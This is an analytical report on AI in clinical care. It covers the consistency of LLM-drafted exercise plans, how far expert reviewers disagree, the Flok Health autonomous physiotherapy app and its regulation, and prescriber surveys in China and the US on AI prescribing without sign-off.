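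All 120 of GPT-4.1's exercise plans were worded differently, compared with 84 of Claude's and 33 of Gemini's. For a woman with knee osteoarthritis, Gemini wrote only two different plans in 20 attempts.

The general content was much more stable. A model's plans for the same patient averaged between 0.90 and 0.96 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means the same meaning. All three models' plans mostly gave light exercise to the patients with medical conditions and moderate exercise to the healthy adults. The plans differed more in their details. For the healthy adults, GPT-4.1's plans most often included four days of exercise a week, and Claude's six.

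Lee counts Gemini's repetition as a weakness and prefers GPT-4.1, which varied its wording but kept the meaning stable. Repetition could help a clinic that delegates to AI, as it does in a refill protocol. If an AI always gave the same plan for the same facts, a specialist could check that plan carefully once. The AI would still have to change the plan when the patient's details changed, which Lee's study didn't test.

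The safety scores are the least informative part of the study. A plan earned one mark each for mentioning contraindications, precautions, symptom monitoring and warnings. The models averaged between 3.93 and 3.99 out of 4. Nearly every plan got full marks, so the scores can't separate safer plans from riskier ones. They also don't show whether a warning is right for the patient.

For example, one of the six patients is a 68-year-old woman with high blood pressure, diabetes, obesity and dizziness. In 17 of Gemini's 20 plans for her, the instructions for strength exercises didn't make clear how hard she should work, yet the safety scores stayed close to the maximum. Gemini wrote only five different plans for her, so the 17 are copies of at most five texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the plans from all three models, including its own, which Lee acknowledges as a possible source of bias.

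More safety wording doesn't necessarily help either. In *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), an earlier study of Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, Lee counted an average of 61 safety-related sentences in each plan for the same woman, against 27 for a healthy 28-year-old. Warning her more makes sense, but she or her GP could easily miss the important sentence among 61.

All these models have newer versions, which may well write better and more complete plans, but human reviewers still won't necessarily agree.

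### What one reviewer's approval is worth

Professionals disagreed about exercise plans before AI wrote any. *Do clinicians prescribe exercise similarly in patients with different cardiovascular diseases?* (Hansen, Rovelo Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) reports on the 53 European clinicians mentioned earlier, who all prescribed for the same five patients. The median programme lasted 12 weeks and the median session 45 minutes, but the middle half of the answers spanned 18 weeks for programmes and 18 minutes for sessions. Some of this spread is reasonable because the figures pool all five patients. But the clinicians had a median of ten years' experience, and their country, profession and experience together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in programme length.

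When a clinic requires approval before action, the patient's plan depends partly on who reviews it. Suppose a clinic sends out any plan that its reviewer scores at 3.5 or more. Based on the average scores in the table above, Experts 1 and 3 would approve the knee osteoarthritis plans and Expert 2 would reject them. Expert 1's approval is therefore weak evidence that another expert would approve. This is true even if the reviewer reads every line, so it is a separate problem from automation bias.

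A second reviewer would help a little, but at the level of agreement in that study, a clinic would need more than 50 experts per plan to get a reliable average score, which is impractical for a walking plan. Services in which patients use AI exercise programmes directly may have nobody checking each session.

The same disagreement makes it hard to test the AI. If a developer reports that its system usually agrees with a senior physiotherapist, but other senior physiotherapists would have written different plans, the system may have just picked up one person's habits. An AI that disagrees with the expert isn't necessarily wrong, either. A fairer test would have several experts write plans for the same patients and check whether the AI differs from them more than they differ from one another.

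Approval can still be useful, because a competent reviewer can stop a terrible plan, and both physiotherapists in Cali and colleagues' study recognised one. Disagreement between experts doesn't always endanger the patient, since two quite different plans may both do some good. It becomes a serious problem when one of the plans could hurt someone and the reviewers can't agree which.

### Limits that reviewers can agree on

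Reviewers of AI-drafted exercise plans may not need to agree on the best plan as long as they agree on what a plan must never do. Professional guidance already sets out many such limits. *Practical guidelines for exercise prescription in different clinical populations*, for example, covers heart disease and cancer and describes conditions that may rule exercise out. Hansen and colleagues compared their clinicians' plans with a digital tool based on guidelines, evidence and the opinions of 33 specialists from 11 countries. The tool includes safety precautions for ten cardiovascular diseases. Cardiac specialists can evidently agree on common rules when they work together, even if they prescribe very differently on their own.

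Reviewers also agree more when the questions are specific. In *Comprehensiveness, Accuracy, and Readability of Exercise Recommendations Provided by an AI-Based Chatbot* (2024), an early study of ChatGPT-3.5, Zaleski reports perfect agreement between two coders who checked exercise advice for 26 groups of people against a published guideline, one category at a time. Lee cites a more recent pilot study in which reviewers answered yes-or-no questions based on guidelines. Their agreement (ICC) was 0.83, and they took 63 per cent less time than with ordinary rating scales.

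In the ChatGPT-3.5 study, eight of the 15 errors that coders found concerned medical clearance. For instance, the chatbot told healthy adults to consult a professional before starting to exercise, although under the guideline, inactive people without symptoms can begin light or moderate exercise without clearance. A score that checks only whether safety wording is present, not whether it is correct, would count that advice in the plan's favour.

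The experts in the Gemini study rated safety on a five-point scale, which invites different opinions about how much risk is acceptable. They were not asked whether a plan broke a particular rule, so their poor agreement on safety doesn't necessarily refute the reply.

In the knee surgery case, both physiotherapists pointed out, without prompting, that ChatGPT's plan did nothing to protect the new ligament and had no objective tests for moving to the next stage. But only one judged the choice of exercises unsafe as written, and they scored it 1 and 3 out of 5. If the clinic had already required every plan to protect the ligament, either physiotherapist would have stopped this one.

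That suggests dividing the review into fixed limits and matters of judgement. The clinic writes the limits as specific yes-or-no questions, and one wrong answer stops the plan, whoever is reviewing it. Within the limits, the reviewer and the patient can choose as they like. For example, the 62-year-old with high blood pressure would get no walking plan while the tightness in her chest is unexplained. Whether she later starts with 15 minutes or 20 is a matter of judgement, and two good physiotherapists might well choose differently.

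Someone still has to write the limits, and the experts who put progression first would fairly object to most lists, because contraindications mainly prevent too much exercise or the wrong kind. The 70-year-old with the bad knee could get a plan that follows every rule but never makes her legs strong enough to prevent the next fall.

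## Physiotherapy services in which AI runs the sessions

In some physiotherapy services, no professional reviews the exercise plan before the patient follows it. The main British example is Flok Health, which treats back pain through a phone app, including for National Health Service (NHS) patients. Its software decides whether to accept a patient, which exercises to give, when to change them and when to end treatment. Flok's physiotherapists and doctors step in only for some patients, so the service belongs at the last step of the working scale, action with escalation only.

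### A session with Flok

Flok's patients watch clips of a real physiotherapist, Kirsty Henderson, demonstrating exercises. After each clip, the app asks multiple-choice questions. All the patient's answers so far determine the next clip, according to Flok Health's *Patient Information* (2025). A screenshot in the BBC's *AI physio app halves wait list for back pain treatment* shows a physiotherapist leaning to one side while the app asks how far the patient can reach, with "my knee" as one option. Flok has to rely on the patient to report this distance, which a physiotherapist in the room would see.

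Edinburgh BioQuarter's announcement about Flok's first trials, *UK's first AI physio clinic trialled by NHS to tackle wait times*, describes the software as a decision engine that Flok wrote in its own programming language to reproduce clinical reasoning. That sounds closer to a large set of written rules than to a chatbot. If so, clinicians can approve much of its behaviour in advance, as they do with a refill protocol. Every night, Flok runs several thousand invented patients through the system to check its responses. This should catch rules that give wrong responses, but probably not errors in situations that nobody at Flok has thought of.

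| Decision | What the AI does | When a person steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Accepts the patient or refers them to a GP or another NHS service | A Flok clinician assesses patients with more complex symptoms |
| Exercises | Chooses them from the patient's answers | A doctor or physiotherapist holds a remote appointment if Flok thinks it necessary |
| Progression | Adjusts treatment as symptoms change | A physiotherapist calls if answers are confusing or alarming |
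| Discharge | Ends treatment or advises on next steps | The patient can message a physiotherapist |

### Who sets the limits

Flok Health itself sets the first limits in its *Terms and Conditions* (2025), which restrict the service to adults in the UK with non-specific low back pain, meaning pain with no identified cause such as a fracture or infection. The company planned to add hip, knee and pelvic health services during 2026, but its approval at the time covered only back pain, according to The Next Web's *Flok Health raises $12.5M to scale an AI physiotherapist* (2026).

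The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates the software as a Class IIa medical device, the second-lowest of four risk classes, which requires certification from an outside body. Digital Health's *AI physiotherapist approved to make autonomous decisions* (2025) reports that the certificate, issued under EU rules, allows the AI to make diagnostic decisions without human supervision. Flok's software had already been sorting patients automatically in trials since 2023, when it was in the lowest class.

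The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates healthcare providers in England, registered Flok in March 2023. The CQC assesses new services before they start, but it has not yet inspected Flok, according to its *Flok Health* page. Registration makes Flok a healthcare provider as well as a software maker, which bears on who is liable for a missed warning sign.

An NHS trust then decides which patients Flok may treat. Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust's contract notice *Flok Health AI MSK Clinic* (November 2025) states that Flok will "fully manage eligible patients" on the trust's behalf, whether they refer themselves, are newly referred by a clinician or are already on the waiting list. The trust therefore delegates the care of a whole group of patients at once, and no physiotherapist has to decide whether the AI suits a particular patient.

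National bodies have given trusts mixed advice. In *Digital technologies for managing non-specific low back pain* (2024), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, assessed 12 digital products. It recommended Flok and four others only for research because they had little or no evidence. NICE reviewed that advice in April 2026 and left it unchanged. In between, NHS England told providers in its *Medium Term Planning Framework* to adopt digital treatments, including ones that deliver care directly if they have the right approval, "typically Class IIa". By February 2026, Flok was available in 11 NHS areas with a combined population of 2.4 million, according to Digital Health's *AI physiotherapy clinic expands across 11 NHS regions* (2026).

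The certificate and the NICE advice don't strictly contradict each other, because certification concerns whether a device is safe and performs as intended, while NICE wants evidence that the NHS should pay for it. The rules may also change, because the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's *Government backs AI Commission recommendations, shaped with CSP input* (2026). Ash James, a director of the society, told the BBC that "there must be human oversight" of such technology. Flok has clinicians on call, but James didn't say whether that is enough oversight.

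### Shorter waits, uncertain benefit

| Figures | Patients | Results |
|---|---|---|
| NHS Lothian trial, 2023 | NHS staff who referred themselves | AI accepted 92% and sent 5% elsewhere; a clinician assessed 3% |
| All four trials, 2023 | More than 1,000 NHS staff | 86% reported improvement; all those surveyed rated Flok at least equal to a human physiotherapist |
| Cambridgeshire trial, 2025 | About 2,500 NHS patients | 98% treated digitally throughout; 80% rated it equal to or better than face-to-face care |
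| Flok's own data, 2026 | Patients treated by Flok | Average gain of 6.16 points on a musculoskeletal health questionnaire |

None of these reports includes a comparison group, and back pain often improves by itself, so they can't establish that the app caused the 6-point gain, even though Digital Health gives 5 points as the threshold for a meaningful change. The fall in satisfaction from 100 to 80 per cent may reflect who took part. Staff who volunteer for an AI service probably like the idea already, whereas one Cambridgeshire patient told the BBC she was "very disappointed" to be offered an app, though she later enjoyed it.

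The evidence on waiting times is stronger. In Cambridgeshire, the average wait for all muscle, bone and joint services fell from 18 weeks to under 10, and the trust saved 856 hours of clinicians' time a month. The AI therefore took on a lot of work, but these figures don't measure how well the patients recovered.

The safety evidence has a more serious gap. After the 2023 trials, Flok reported that, as far as it knew, the AI had missed no red flags (symptoms that suggest a dangerous cause). The company had checked the AI's triage by following up patients the AI sent to other services, but a patient with a missed red flag would be among those the AI accepted.

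### When the physiotherapist keeps the decision

Large digital physiotherapy companies in the United States describe a more cautious arrangement. In a MedCity News opinion piece, Claire Morrow, head of clinical consulting at Hinge Health, writes that a camera and software can follow a patient's movements at home. If the patient seems to find an exercise too easy, the software recommends a harder version for the physical therapist to review. The therapist "remains the primary decision maker" and, at least when exercises are made harder, approves the change before it takes effect.

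The patient may get a harder exercise sooner than under ordinary care, since the therapist can approve it between appointments. Flok's patients don't have to wait for anyone to approve it. But a therapist who knows the patient might turn down a progression because of something the camera can't detect, such as a bad night's sleep or a new medicine. Morrow gives no figures on how often therapists reject a recommendation, so it is hard to tell how much control they have in practice. A therapist with hundreds of patients could end up approving nearly everything.

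Services can also have a human check patients at the start. One supplier's submission to NICE describes an online form to screen for red flags, followed by a one-to-one video call in which a physiotherapist assesses the patient. Kaia Health requires users of its back pain app to have had a medical examination to exclude other causes. If the AI then only has to adjust the exercises, its task is much easier than if it must also decide whether the patient should be exercising at all.

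NICE cleared Hinge Health for NHS use while it gathers more evidence, a better rating than Flok's. NICE based this on the evidence available and didn't cite the degree of autonomy as a reason.

### How risky were 944 exercises?

Few studies have checked the exercises that an AI gives to real patients without a professional's approval. Griefahn, Zalpour and Luedtke (2024) did so in *Identifying the risk of exercises, recommended by an artificial intelligence*. They studied an app from the German company medicalmotion, with which one of them is affiliated. The app uses if-then rules written by experts. They took the records of 80 users with muscle or joint pain and asked 20 experienced physiotherapists to judge whether each of the 944 exercises the app had recommended was risky for that user.

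The reported figure of 0.08 per cent for risky exercises is misleadingly low. It includes only the 14 exercises that three physiotherapists agreed were risky, and apparently divides them by all 18,880 individual ratings. Those 14 are 1.5 per cent of the 944 exercises. At least one of the 20 physiotherapists objected to each of 247 exercises, or 26 per cent. But no more than four objected to any one exercise, so a majority vote would have passed them all.

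Measured agreement between the raters depends just as much on the method. Physiotherapists found nothing risky in 90.5 per cent of their reviews of a patient's whole set of exercises. Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.017. Griefahn and colleagues prefer another coefficient, which came to 0.634, because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same.

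The low kappa matters because the physiotherapists hardly agreed on which exercises were unsuitable, although they agreed that most were fine. If each had flagged one patient in ten at random, any two would have agreed on 82 per cent of patients (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A coefficient of 0.634 corresponds to almost exactly that level of agreement. One physiotherapist found a risky exercise for 34 of the 80 patients.

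The physiotherapists' objections partly matched what patients reported. Patients found the stretching and relaxation exercises that physiotherapists had flagged more uncomfortable, scoring them 4.65 on a scale from 0 (painful) to 10 (not noticeable), against 5.56 for the others. There was no such difference for mobility exercises, and only 12 of the 944 were strength exercises, too few to judge.

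The study defined risk as a possible increase in pain or discomfort. This definition excluded falls, heart attacks and delayed diagnoses, so the results can't show that the app is safe in those respects. One advantage of written rules is that they can be revised, and the company added three and adjusted several others after the study.

### Why exercise got there before drugs

AI has reached this degree of independence in exercise with less dispute than in drug treatment, and there are good reasons for that.

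| | Back exercises | Renewing a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Usual harm from a poor decision | Soreness or a flare-up of pain | Side effects, an interaction or an untreated illness |
| Can the patient stop? | Yes, in the middle of a movement | Not a dose already swallowed, and some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly |
| Who may provide it | Almost anyone may give exercise advice | Only people the law allows to prescribe |
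| Earlier assessment by a clinician | Possibly none, if patients refer themselves | Yes, by whoever first prescribed the drug |

Patients also notice harm from exercise sooner than harm from drugs. A stretch that goes too far hurts at once, while an ACE inhibitor can raise potassium for weeks without the patient feeling anything. Britain protects the title "physiotherapist", but a gym instructor or a video can still recommend back exercises. A company that automates exercise advice therefore has to satisfy the rules on medical devices and healthcare providers, but it doesn't need a change in the law on who may prescribe.

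The last row of the table supports the opposite conclusion. An AI that only renews prescriptions, as in Utah's pilots, relies on a clinician's earlier assessment, but when someone refers themselves to Flok, the AI may be the first to assess their back pain. Unlike choosing a stretch, deciding that the pain is harmless enough to treat with stretches is not a low-risk decision.

### Three hard cases

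Cauda equina syndrome, in which something compresses the nerve roots at the base of the spine, shows why. It can start as back pain with sciatica, and the warning signs include numbness around the genitals and loss of bladder or bowel control. epocrates' *Cauda equina syndrome* classes it as a neurosurgical emergency in which delay may cause permanent disability. Even if the exercises themselves do no damage, time spent on them delays surgery.

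Software can ask every patient about these symptoms every time, while a tired clinician may forget. But patients don't always recognise numbness as important, and some are embarrassed to mention their bladder. A physiotherapist who notices hesitation can ask again in a different way, whereas a multiple-choice question records only the answer. NICE's committee advised that any service open to self-referral needs safeguards to identify red flags and escalate them.

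Human triage isn't perfect either. In *Low back pain*, an observational study of a London clinic, GPs had already screened the 687 patients they referred for simple back or nerve root pain, yet two further patients turned out to have organic disease, one of them a spinal abscess. At that rate, a service with 2,500 patients, the number Flok took on in Cambridgeshire, would see about seven such cases. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two cases at one clinic, but it suggests that a trial of a thousand people is too small to show that an AI reliably catches rare emergencies.

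Chest pain on exertion is a different problem because the danger is unrelated to the back. Suppose the 62-year-old woman who messaged her GP about a tight chest also has backache and signs up for an exercise app. Flok, one such app, saves its sessions to the patient's health record, but its terms describe the treatment as personalised from information the patient provides. The app could clear her for exercise if it doesn't ask about her chest, or if she doesn't mention the tightness because she thinks it's irrelevant to her back. The *Instruction for use* for ViViRA, another exercise app, notes that its study excluded people with a history of cardiovascular events.

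Being able to stop an exercise at once does little to protect a patient at high risk of falling. If a 70-year-old loses her balance while standing on one leg, stopping the exercise won't keep her from falling. A physiotherapist beside her could hold her arm, and so could let her try a harder exercise than would be safe alone. An app can't hold her, so it may have to keep her on seated exercises. Flok's planned hip and knee services would probably attract more patients like her than its back pain service does.

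## What prescribers say they would hand over: surveys in China and the United States

A company can offer exercises for the back without asking many physiotherapists, but software that prescribes drugs depends more on legally authorised prescribers. Two recent surveys asked prescribers about using AI, and the results look contradictory. In China, 78 per cent of 2,708 hospital doctors expected to be ready to prescribe with AI within five years. In the United States, only 24 per cent of 136 prescribers would let AI renew a low-risk drug for an uncomplicated patient without a clinician's sign-off, and even fewer supported anything riskier.

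The two groups may disagree much less than those figures suggest, because the researchers asked them about different kinds of AI prescribing.

### 2,708 hospital doctors in China

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, surveyed internists and surgeons at 76 hospitals in 14 provinces between May and September 2025. The provinces ranged from rich to fairly poor, and the hospitals from large academic centres to community clinics. Managers at each hospital invited the doctors and tried to balance specialties and ranks. The sample is probably more representative than one from an open online poll, but the hospitals and doctors were not a random sample, and three-quarters of the respondents worked at top-tier hospitals.

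Of the 3,493 doctors who began the survey, 271 didn't finish. The researchers discarded another 514 responses because the doctor took less than three minutes or gave implausible or inconsistent answers. They acknowledge that these doctors may be less enthusiastic about AI. But even if none of them expected to be ready within five years, the 2,117 doctors who did would make up 61 per cent of everyone who started. We know even less about the doctors whom the managers never invited.

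The 78 per cent comes from the last question, in which doctors estimated how many years it would take them to become ready "to use AI to prescribe a drug", with choices from a year or less to never. The answer is a forecast, so a doctor who dislikes the idea could still expect to be ready in three years because the hospital will insist on it. Being ready to use AI to prescribe just one drug would also be enough. A similar question about the respondents' hospitals gave a higher figure, 82 per cent, but Shen, Gong and colleagues (2025), who published the survey's protocol as *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, worded it to ask when at least one doctor at the hospital would be ready.

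The doctors also chose the settings in which AI prescribing should begin, and they could pick more than one.

| Setting for first use | Share of doctors |
|---|---|
| Standard treatment guidelines exist | 74% |
| The decision is whether to continue a current treatment | 55% |
| The decision depends on many variables | 44% |
| Waiting for a human could cause a critical delay | 24% |
| Qualified staff are in short supply | 11% |
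| None | 2% |

The two most popular settings involve fairly simple decisions that a doctor can check quickly. Having many variables makes a decision hard both to make and to check. The same research team had already tested AI on such a decision in a drug trial with transplant patients. A doctor who supports using AI for both kinds of decision may need quite different safeguards for each.

Zhang and colleagues take the low figure for staff shortages to mean that most doctors expect skilled physicians to remain indispensable. It could also mean that the large hospitals where most respondents worked have enough doctors.

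Respondents ranked five qualities of a prescribing AI from 1 (most important) to 5. Convenience and proven effectiveness ranked highest, with average ranks of 1.9 and 2.0, while explainability, governance and transparency averaged between 3.5 and 3.8. Doctors may still require a quality they ranked low, since 81 per cent also said they would need to know at least some technical details before adopting a system.

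### What a preference for autonomy leaves open

Sixty-six per cent of the doctors valued their own autonomy above an AI's effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these doctors prefer conditional to fully autonomous AI. By "conditional" they mean that the AI fills in a prescription and the doctor clicks "Submit" to accept it, edits it first, or clicks "Void". This counts as approval before action on the working scale, because nothing happens until the doctor clicks.

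The doctors chose which was more important to them: that a medical AI system delivers what it promises, or that it doesn't affect their own autonomy. They never compared AI with conditional autonomy to AI with full autonomy. One doctor might choose her own autonomy because she wants AI only to provide information, or because she fears that managers will penalise her for overruling it. Another might choose effectiveness because a tool that doesn't work is useless, but still insist on signing every prescription. The researchers would wrongly count the first doctor as a supporter of conditional autonomy and, by implication, the second as a supporter of full autonomy.

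The question also concerned medical AI in general, which includes software that reads scans.

The conclusion may still be true. Doctors who value their autonomy would probably want the final say, as would many who chose effectiveness, so the share who want it could be well above 66 per cent. The researchers could have measured this directly by describing both arrangements and asking doctors to choose.

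### Optimists and pragmatists

Zhang and colleagues also divided the respondents into two psychological types, which they call optimists and pragmatists. They applied hierarchical clustering, a method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, to the last 22 of the survey's 32 questions. The two groups were almost equal in size.

Eighty per cent of optimists agreed that AI would transform healthcare, compared with 64 per cent of pragmatists. Pragmatists were more likely to want checks: 65 per cent said the AI must explain itself when it disagrees with the doctor, and 68 per cent wanted a trustworthy way to monitor its quality, bias and safety. The figures for optimists work out at 29 and 40 per cent.

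The split is too unstable to show that there are two types of doctor. To test it, the researchers drew 1,000 new samples from their own respondents (bootstrapping) and repeated the clustering on each. Optimists made up 64.5 per cent of these samples on average, with a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points, so a share anywhere from about half to four-fifths would be unremarkable. If the doctors fell into two clearly separate groups, chance would move the share by only about one point in a sample this large.

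The doctors may range from wary to keen, with no natural dividing line. Hierarchical clustering will divide any set of people into two groups if the researcher stops at two. Differences between the groups' answers are weak evidence of distinct types, because the researchers used those answers to form the groups. Shen and colleagues expected distinct types before the survey and suggested optimists and pessimists as a plausible result, but they found optimists and pragmatists. Even among the pragmatists, 75 per cent expected to be ready within five years, compared with 82 per cent of the optimists.

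Some findings about who was more optimistic are more reliable than the types themselves. Specialty and hospital tier hardly mattered. Optimists made up 52 per cent of surgeons and 49 per cent of internists. They made up 51 per cent of respondents at top-tier hospitals, 46 per cent in the middle tier and 50 per cent in the lowest. Men's odds of being optimists were about 1.5 times women's after adjustment for age, rank and other factors. The researchers attribute roughly a quarter of that difference to men's greater self-reported experience with medical AI. The rest is less certain, because it was not statistically significant in a third of the repeated samples.

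Experience with AI was the strongest predictor of being an optimist. Doctors who rated themselves good at using medical AI had about three times the odds, and the link was significant in 99 per cent of the repeated samples.

Zhang and colleagues say that differences in exposure to AI cause the differences in optimism. But they surveyed each doctor only once, so they can't tell whether using AI makes doctors optimistic or optimistic doctors use it more. Doctors also rated their own skill, and someone who tends to agree with positive statements would score high on both skill and optimism. The researchers recommend more AI training, but this may make few doctors more optimistic if optimism is what leads them to use AI.

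### What American prescribers would allow without sign-off

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American prescribers online. Three-quarters were doctors, and nearly all the rest were nurse practitioners. Most came from one university-affiliated hospital system.

The researchers asked the prescribers whether they would support or oppose AI agents prescribing "without requiring clinician sign-off". The prescribers answered separately for renewals and new prescriptions, for low-risk and high-risk drugs, and for patients with and without complex medical needs.

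Renewals of low-risk drugs got by far the most support, with 23.5 per cent of respondents (32 people) in favour for uncomplicated patients and 14 per cent (19 people) for complex ones. For every other combination, 5 per cent or less were in favour and more than 83 per cent were opposed. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about seven points on the 23.5 per cent, but no plausible correction would produce a majority.

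Prescribers were about as reluctant to hand over to AI a new prescription for a low-risk drug as a renewal of a high-risk one. They therefore seem to consider more than the drug's risk, perhaps because a renewal rests on a clinician's earlier judgement.

The questionnaire didn't define "low-risk". One doctor might call the 62-year-old woman's ACE inhibitor low-risk because so many people take it without trouble, while another might not because it can raise potassium. Some of the opposition to renewals may also have little to do with the drug. One respondent said refill requests help clinicians track how often they see a patient and when the next visit is due. If AI renewed the woman's tablets by itself, her doctor might not notice that she hadn't come in for two years.

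### The 67 per cent

LaRocco and colleagues then asked about a safeguard in which the AI stops and passes the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. They want that confidence to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right. When asked how the safeguard would affect their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67 per cent of respondents chose the strongest answer, which was that they would not permit AI prescribing without it.

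The 67 per cent figure doesn't show how many respondents would permit AI prescribing with the safeguard, because the four possible answers didn't include one for people who would refuse either way. A doctor who objects to all AI prescribing could truthfully choose the strongest answer, since she wouldn't permit it without the safeguard. Many respondents probably did this, given how few supported AI prescribing in the earlier questions. LaRocco and colleagues accept that the safeguard is not enough to persuade clinicians. They could have repeated the earlier questions with the safeguard in place to learn how many respondents changed their minds.

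The respondents also compared two AIs that escalate cases, one calibrated and one uncalibrated, with an AI that never escalates. On a scale where 3 meant equally safe, the calibrated AI averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so respondents rated uncalibrated escalation as less safe than none. That could be sensible, because an AI with misplaced confidence may escalate the easy cases and keep the dangerous ones, while clinicians assume they are seeing everything that matters. But the questionnaire explained escalation and not calibration, so some respondents may have rated the second AI lower because "uncalibrated" sounds like a fault.

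Only 5 per cent of prescribers wanted the AI company to decide how confident an AI must be to act alone, while 60 per cent chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or another oversight body. The Chinese doctors had similar views about who should set standards for AI prescribing, with 75 per cent wanting medical societies involved, 69 per cent regulators and 68 per cent hospitals.

LaRocco and colleagues argue that an AI that met their conditions would have little autonomy left and would be more like a closely supervised decision-support tool. That depends on how often it refers cases to a clinician. If it referred one renewal in 50, most patients would still get their tablets without a clinician's involvement.

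### What an escalated case should show

A clinician who receives an escalated case could see the AI's preferred drug, a list of options or only the patient's data. LaRocco and colleagues asked which would be best for two kinds of AI uncertainty. The first, aleatoric uncertainty, arises when several drugs are reasonable and the evidence doesn't clearly favour any of them. The second, epistemic uncertainty, arises when the AI's training data contains few patients like the current one.

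| What the clinician should see | Several reasonable drugs | Unfamiliar kind of patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with the AI's confidence in each | 71% | 37% |
| Patient data only (abstention) | 15% | 47% |

The change between the columns makes sense. A list saves the doctor time when several drugs are reasonable. But if the AI has little data on similar patients, its list may be little better than a guess, and a tired doctor may still pick the drug at the top.

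LaRocco and colleagues think the AI should always abstain in the second situation, but fewer than half of the respondents agreed. The 37 per cent who still wanted a list may have thought they could ignore a bad suggestion. About 23 per cent said they would review both cases the same way. Real cases may combine the two kinds of uncertainty. For example, a pregnant woman with a rare kidney disease may be unlike anyone in the training data and also have three reasonable drugs to choose from.

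### Who should take the blame

LaRocco and colleagues also described four cases in which an AI issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In the first two, the AI neither escalated the case nor told the clinician how confident it was. In the other two it did both, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Within each pair, the AI had low confidence in one case and high confidence in the other. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient on a scale from 0 to 5.

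On average, they held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in all four cases. The gap was smallest when an AI with low confidence escalated the case and the clinician agreed.

This comparison is weak evidence of how clinicians see their own responsibility, because it averages the clinician's rating with the patient's, which was the lowest every time. If a respondent gave the clinician 4, the patient 0 and each organisation 3, the organisations would average 3 and the clinician and patient would average 2, even though the respondent blamed the clinician most.

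LaRocco and colleagues also conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI discloses its confidence. But in the cases where the AI did so, the clinician had also approved the prescription. Most people would hold someone more responsible for a decision they had approved, so comparing the cases can't separate the two effects. The fourth case is rather artificial, since an AI that escalates when its confidence is low would not normally escalate a high-confidence case.

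Two smaller differences are more informative, although they come from exploratory comparisons and are tiny on a scale from 0 to 5. When the AI hadn't escalated, respondents blamed the AI company 0.29 points more if the AI had been confident. When it had escalated and the clinician had agreed, they blamed the clinician 0.16 points less if the AI had been confident. Respondents may have felt that a confident AI is harder to overrule.

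In their written comments, prescribers worried most about being held responsible for AI's mistakes. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." The Chinese researchers asked doctors who should be paid when AI prescribes, and 42 per cent said physicians should be among those paid. However, none of the survey's 32 questions was about liability.

### Two kinds of AI prescribing

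| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,708 hospital doctors | 136 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| Invitation | From hospital managers, to a supervised session | By email, to an online survey |
| Main question | When will you be ready to use AI to prescribe a drug? | Do you support AI prescribing without sign-off? |
| Drug and patient | Not specified | Four kinds of prescription, two kinds of patient |
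| Clinician's check | On each prescription, according to the planned introduction | Not required |
| Already using AI | 85% | 86% |
| Main result | 78% within five years | 24% at most |

The wording is the most obvious explanation for the opposite results. The American researchers explicitly removed the clinician's sign-off. The Chinese researchers planned to begin each session with a 50-second video that kept the doctor's check in its definition of AI prescribing. In the script Shen and colleagues published, the AI chooses a drug, and the prescription goes ahead automatically if the doctor thinks it is safe, reasonable and economical. Zhang and colleagues don't mention the video in their results, so it isn't certain that the doctors saw it. If they didn't, they had to decide for themselves what AI prescribing meant.

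A doctor could easily agree with both majorities. She might expect to use software that drafts a renewal for her to check, but oppose software that sends the renewal to the pharmacy by itself. The Chinese doctors could also answer with the easiest case they knew in mind, such as a routine drug with a clear guideline, while the Americans had to consider high-risk drugs and complex patients too.

How strict clinicians appear about AI can depend on how a survey question is worded. Sermo, which runs an online network for doctors, questioned 116 American clinicians within five hours on one day in July 2026 for *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*. Of these, 99 per cent agreed that physicians should keep final authority over recommendations made with AI's help, but only 42 per cent said a physician must always review AI recommendations before patients see them. Another 49 per cent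 would skip the review in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and 9 per cent would skip it in most situations. The survey was small and quick, and it covered recommendations rather than prescriptions, so its figures can't be compared directly with the 24 per cent.

*Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from several continents and found a similar pattern among mental health staff. Clinicians were more open to AI when they kept their oversight and the clinical risk was low, and more cautious when it acted more autonomously. They were most comfortable using it for paperwork, such as case notes. Twenty of the studies included psychiatrists, but many of the other participants were counsellors or social workers, who generally don't prescribe.

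Thompson (2026) reports in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* that patients were more comfortable than doctors with AI-driven decisions, as long as human oversight remained.

### Experience, sampling and country

Experience with AI doesn't look like a good explanation for the gap. In China, 85 per cent of the doctors said they had experience with medical AI. Among the American prescribers, 86 per cent used AI in their jobs, so their opposition can't come from never having tried it. This is only a partial test, because the questions weren't identical and the American figure includes simple uses such as voice-to-text.

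LaRocco and colleagues' respondents probably used AI more than most of their colleagues did. In Verasight's *Physicians Survey*, which covered 839 American doctors in July and August 2025, 54 per cent used no AI in their practice. Use has since grown. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 doctors in January and February, and 72 per cent of those who answered the question about AI use reported at least one use in their practice. If experience with AI makes prescribers more willing to delegate, a typical group of American doctors might have been even more opposed than these respondents.

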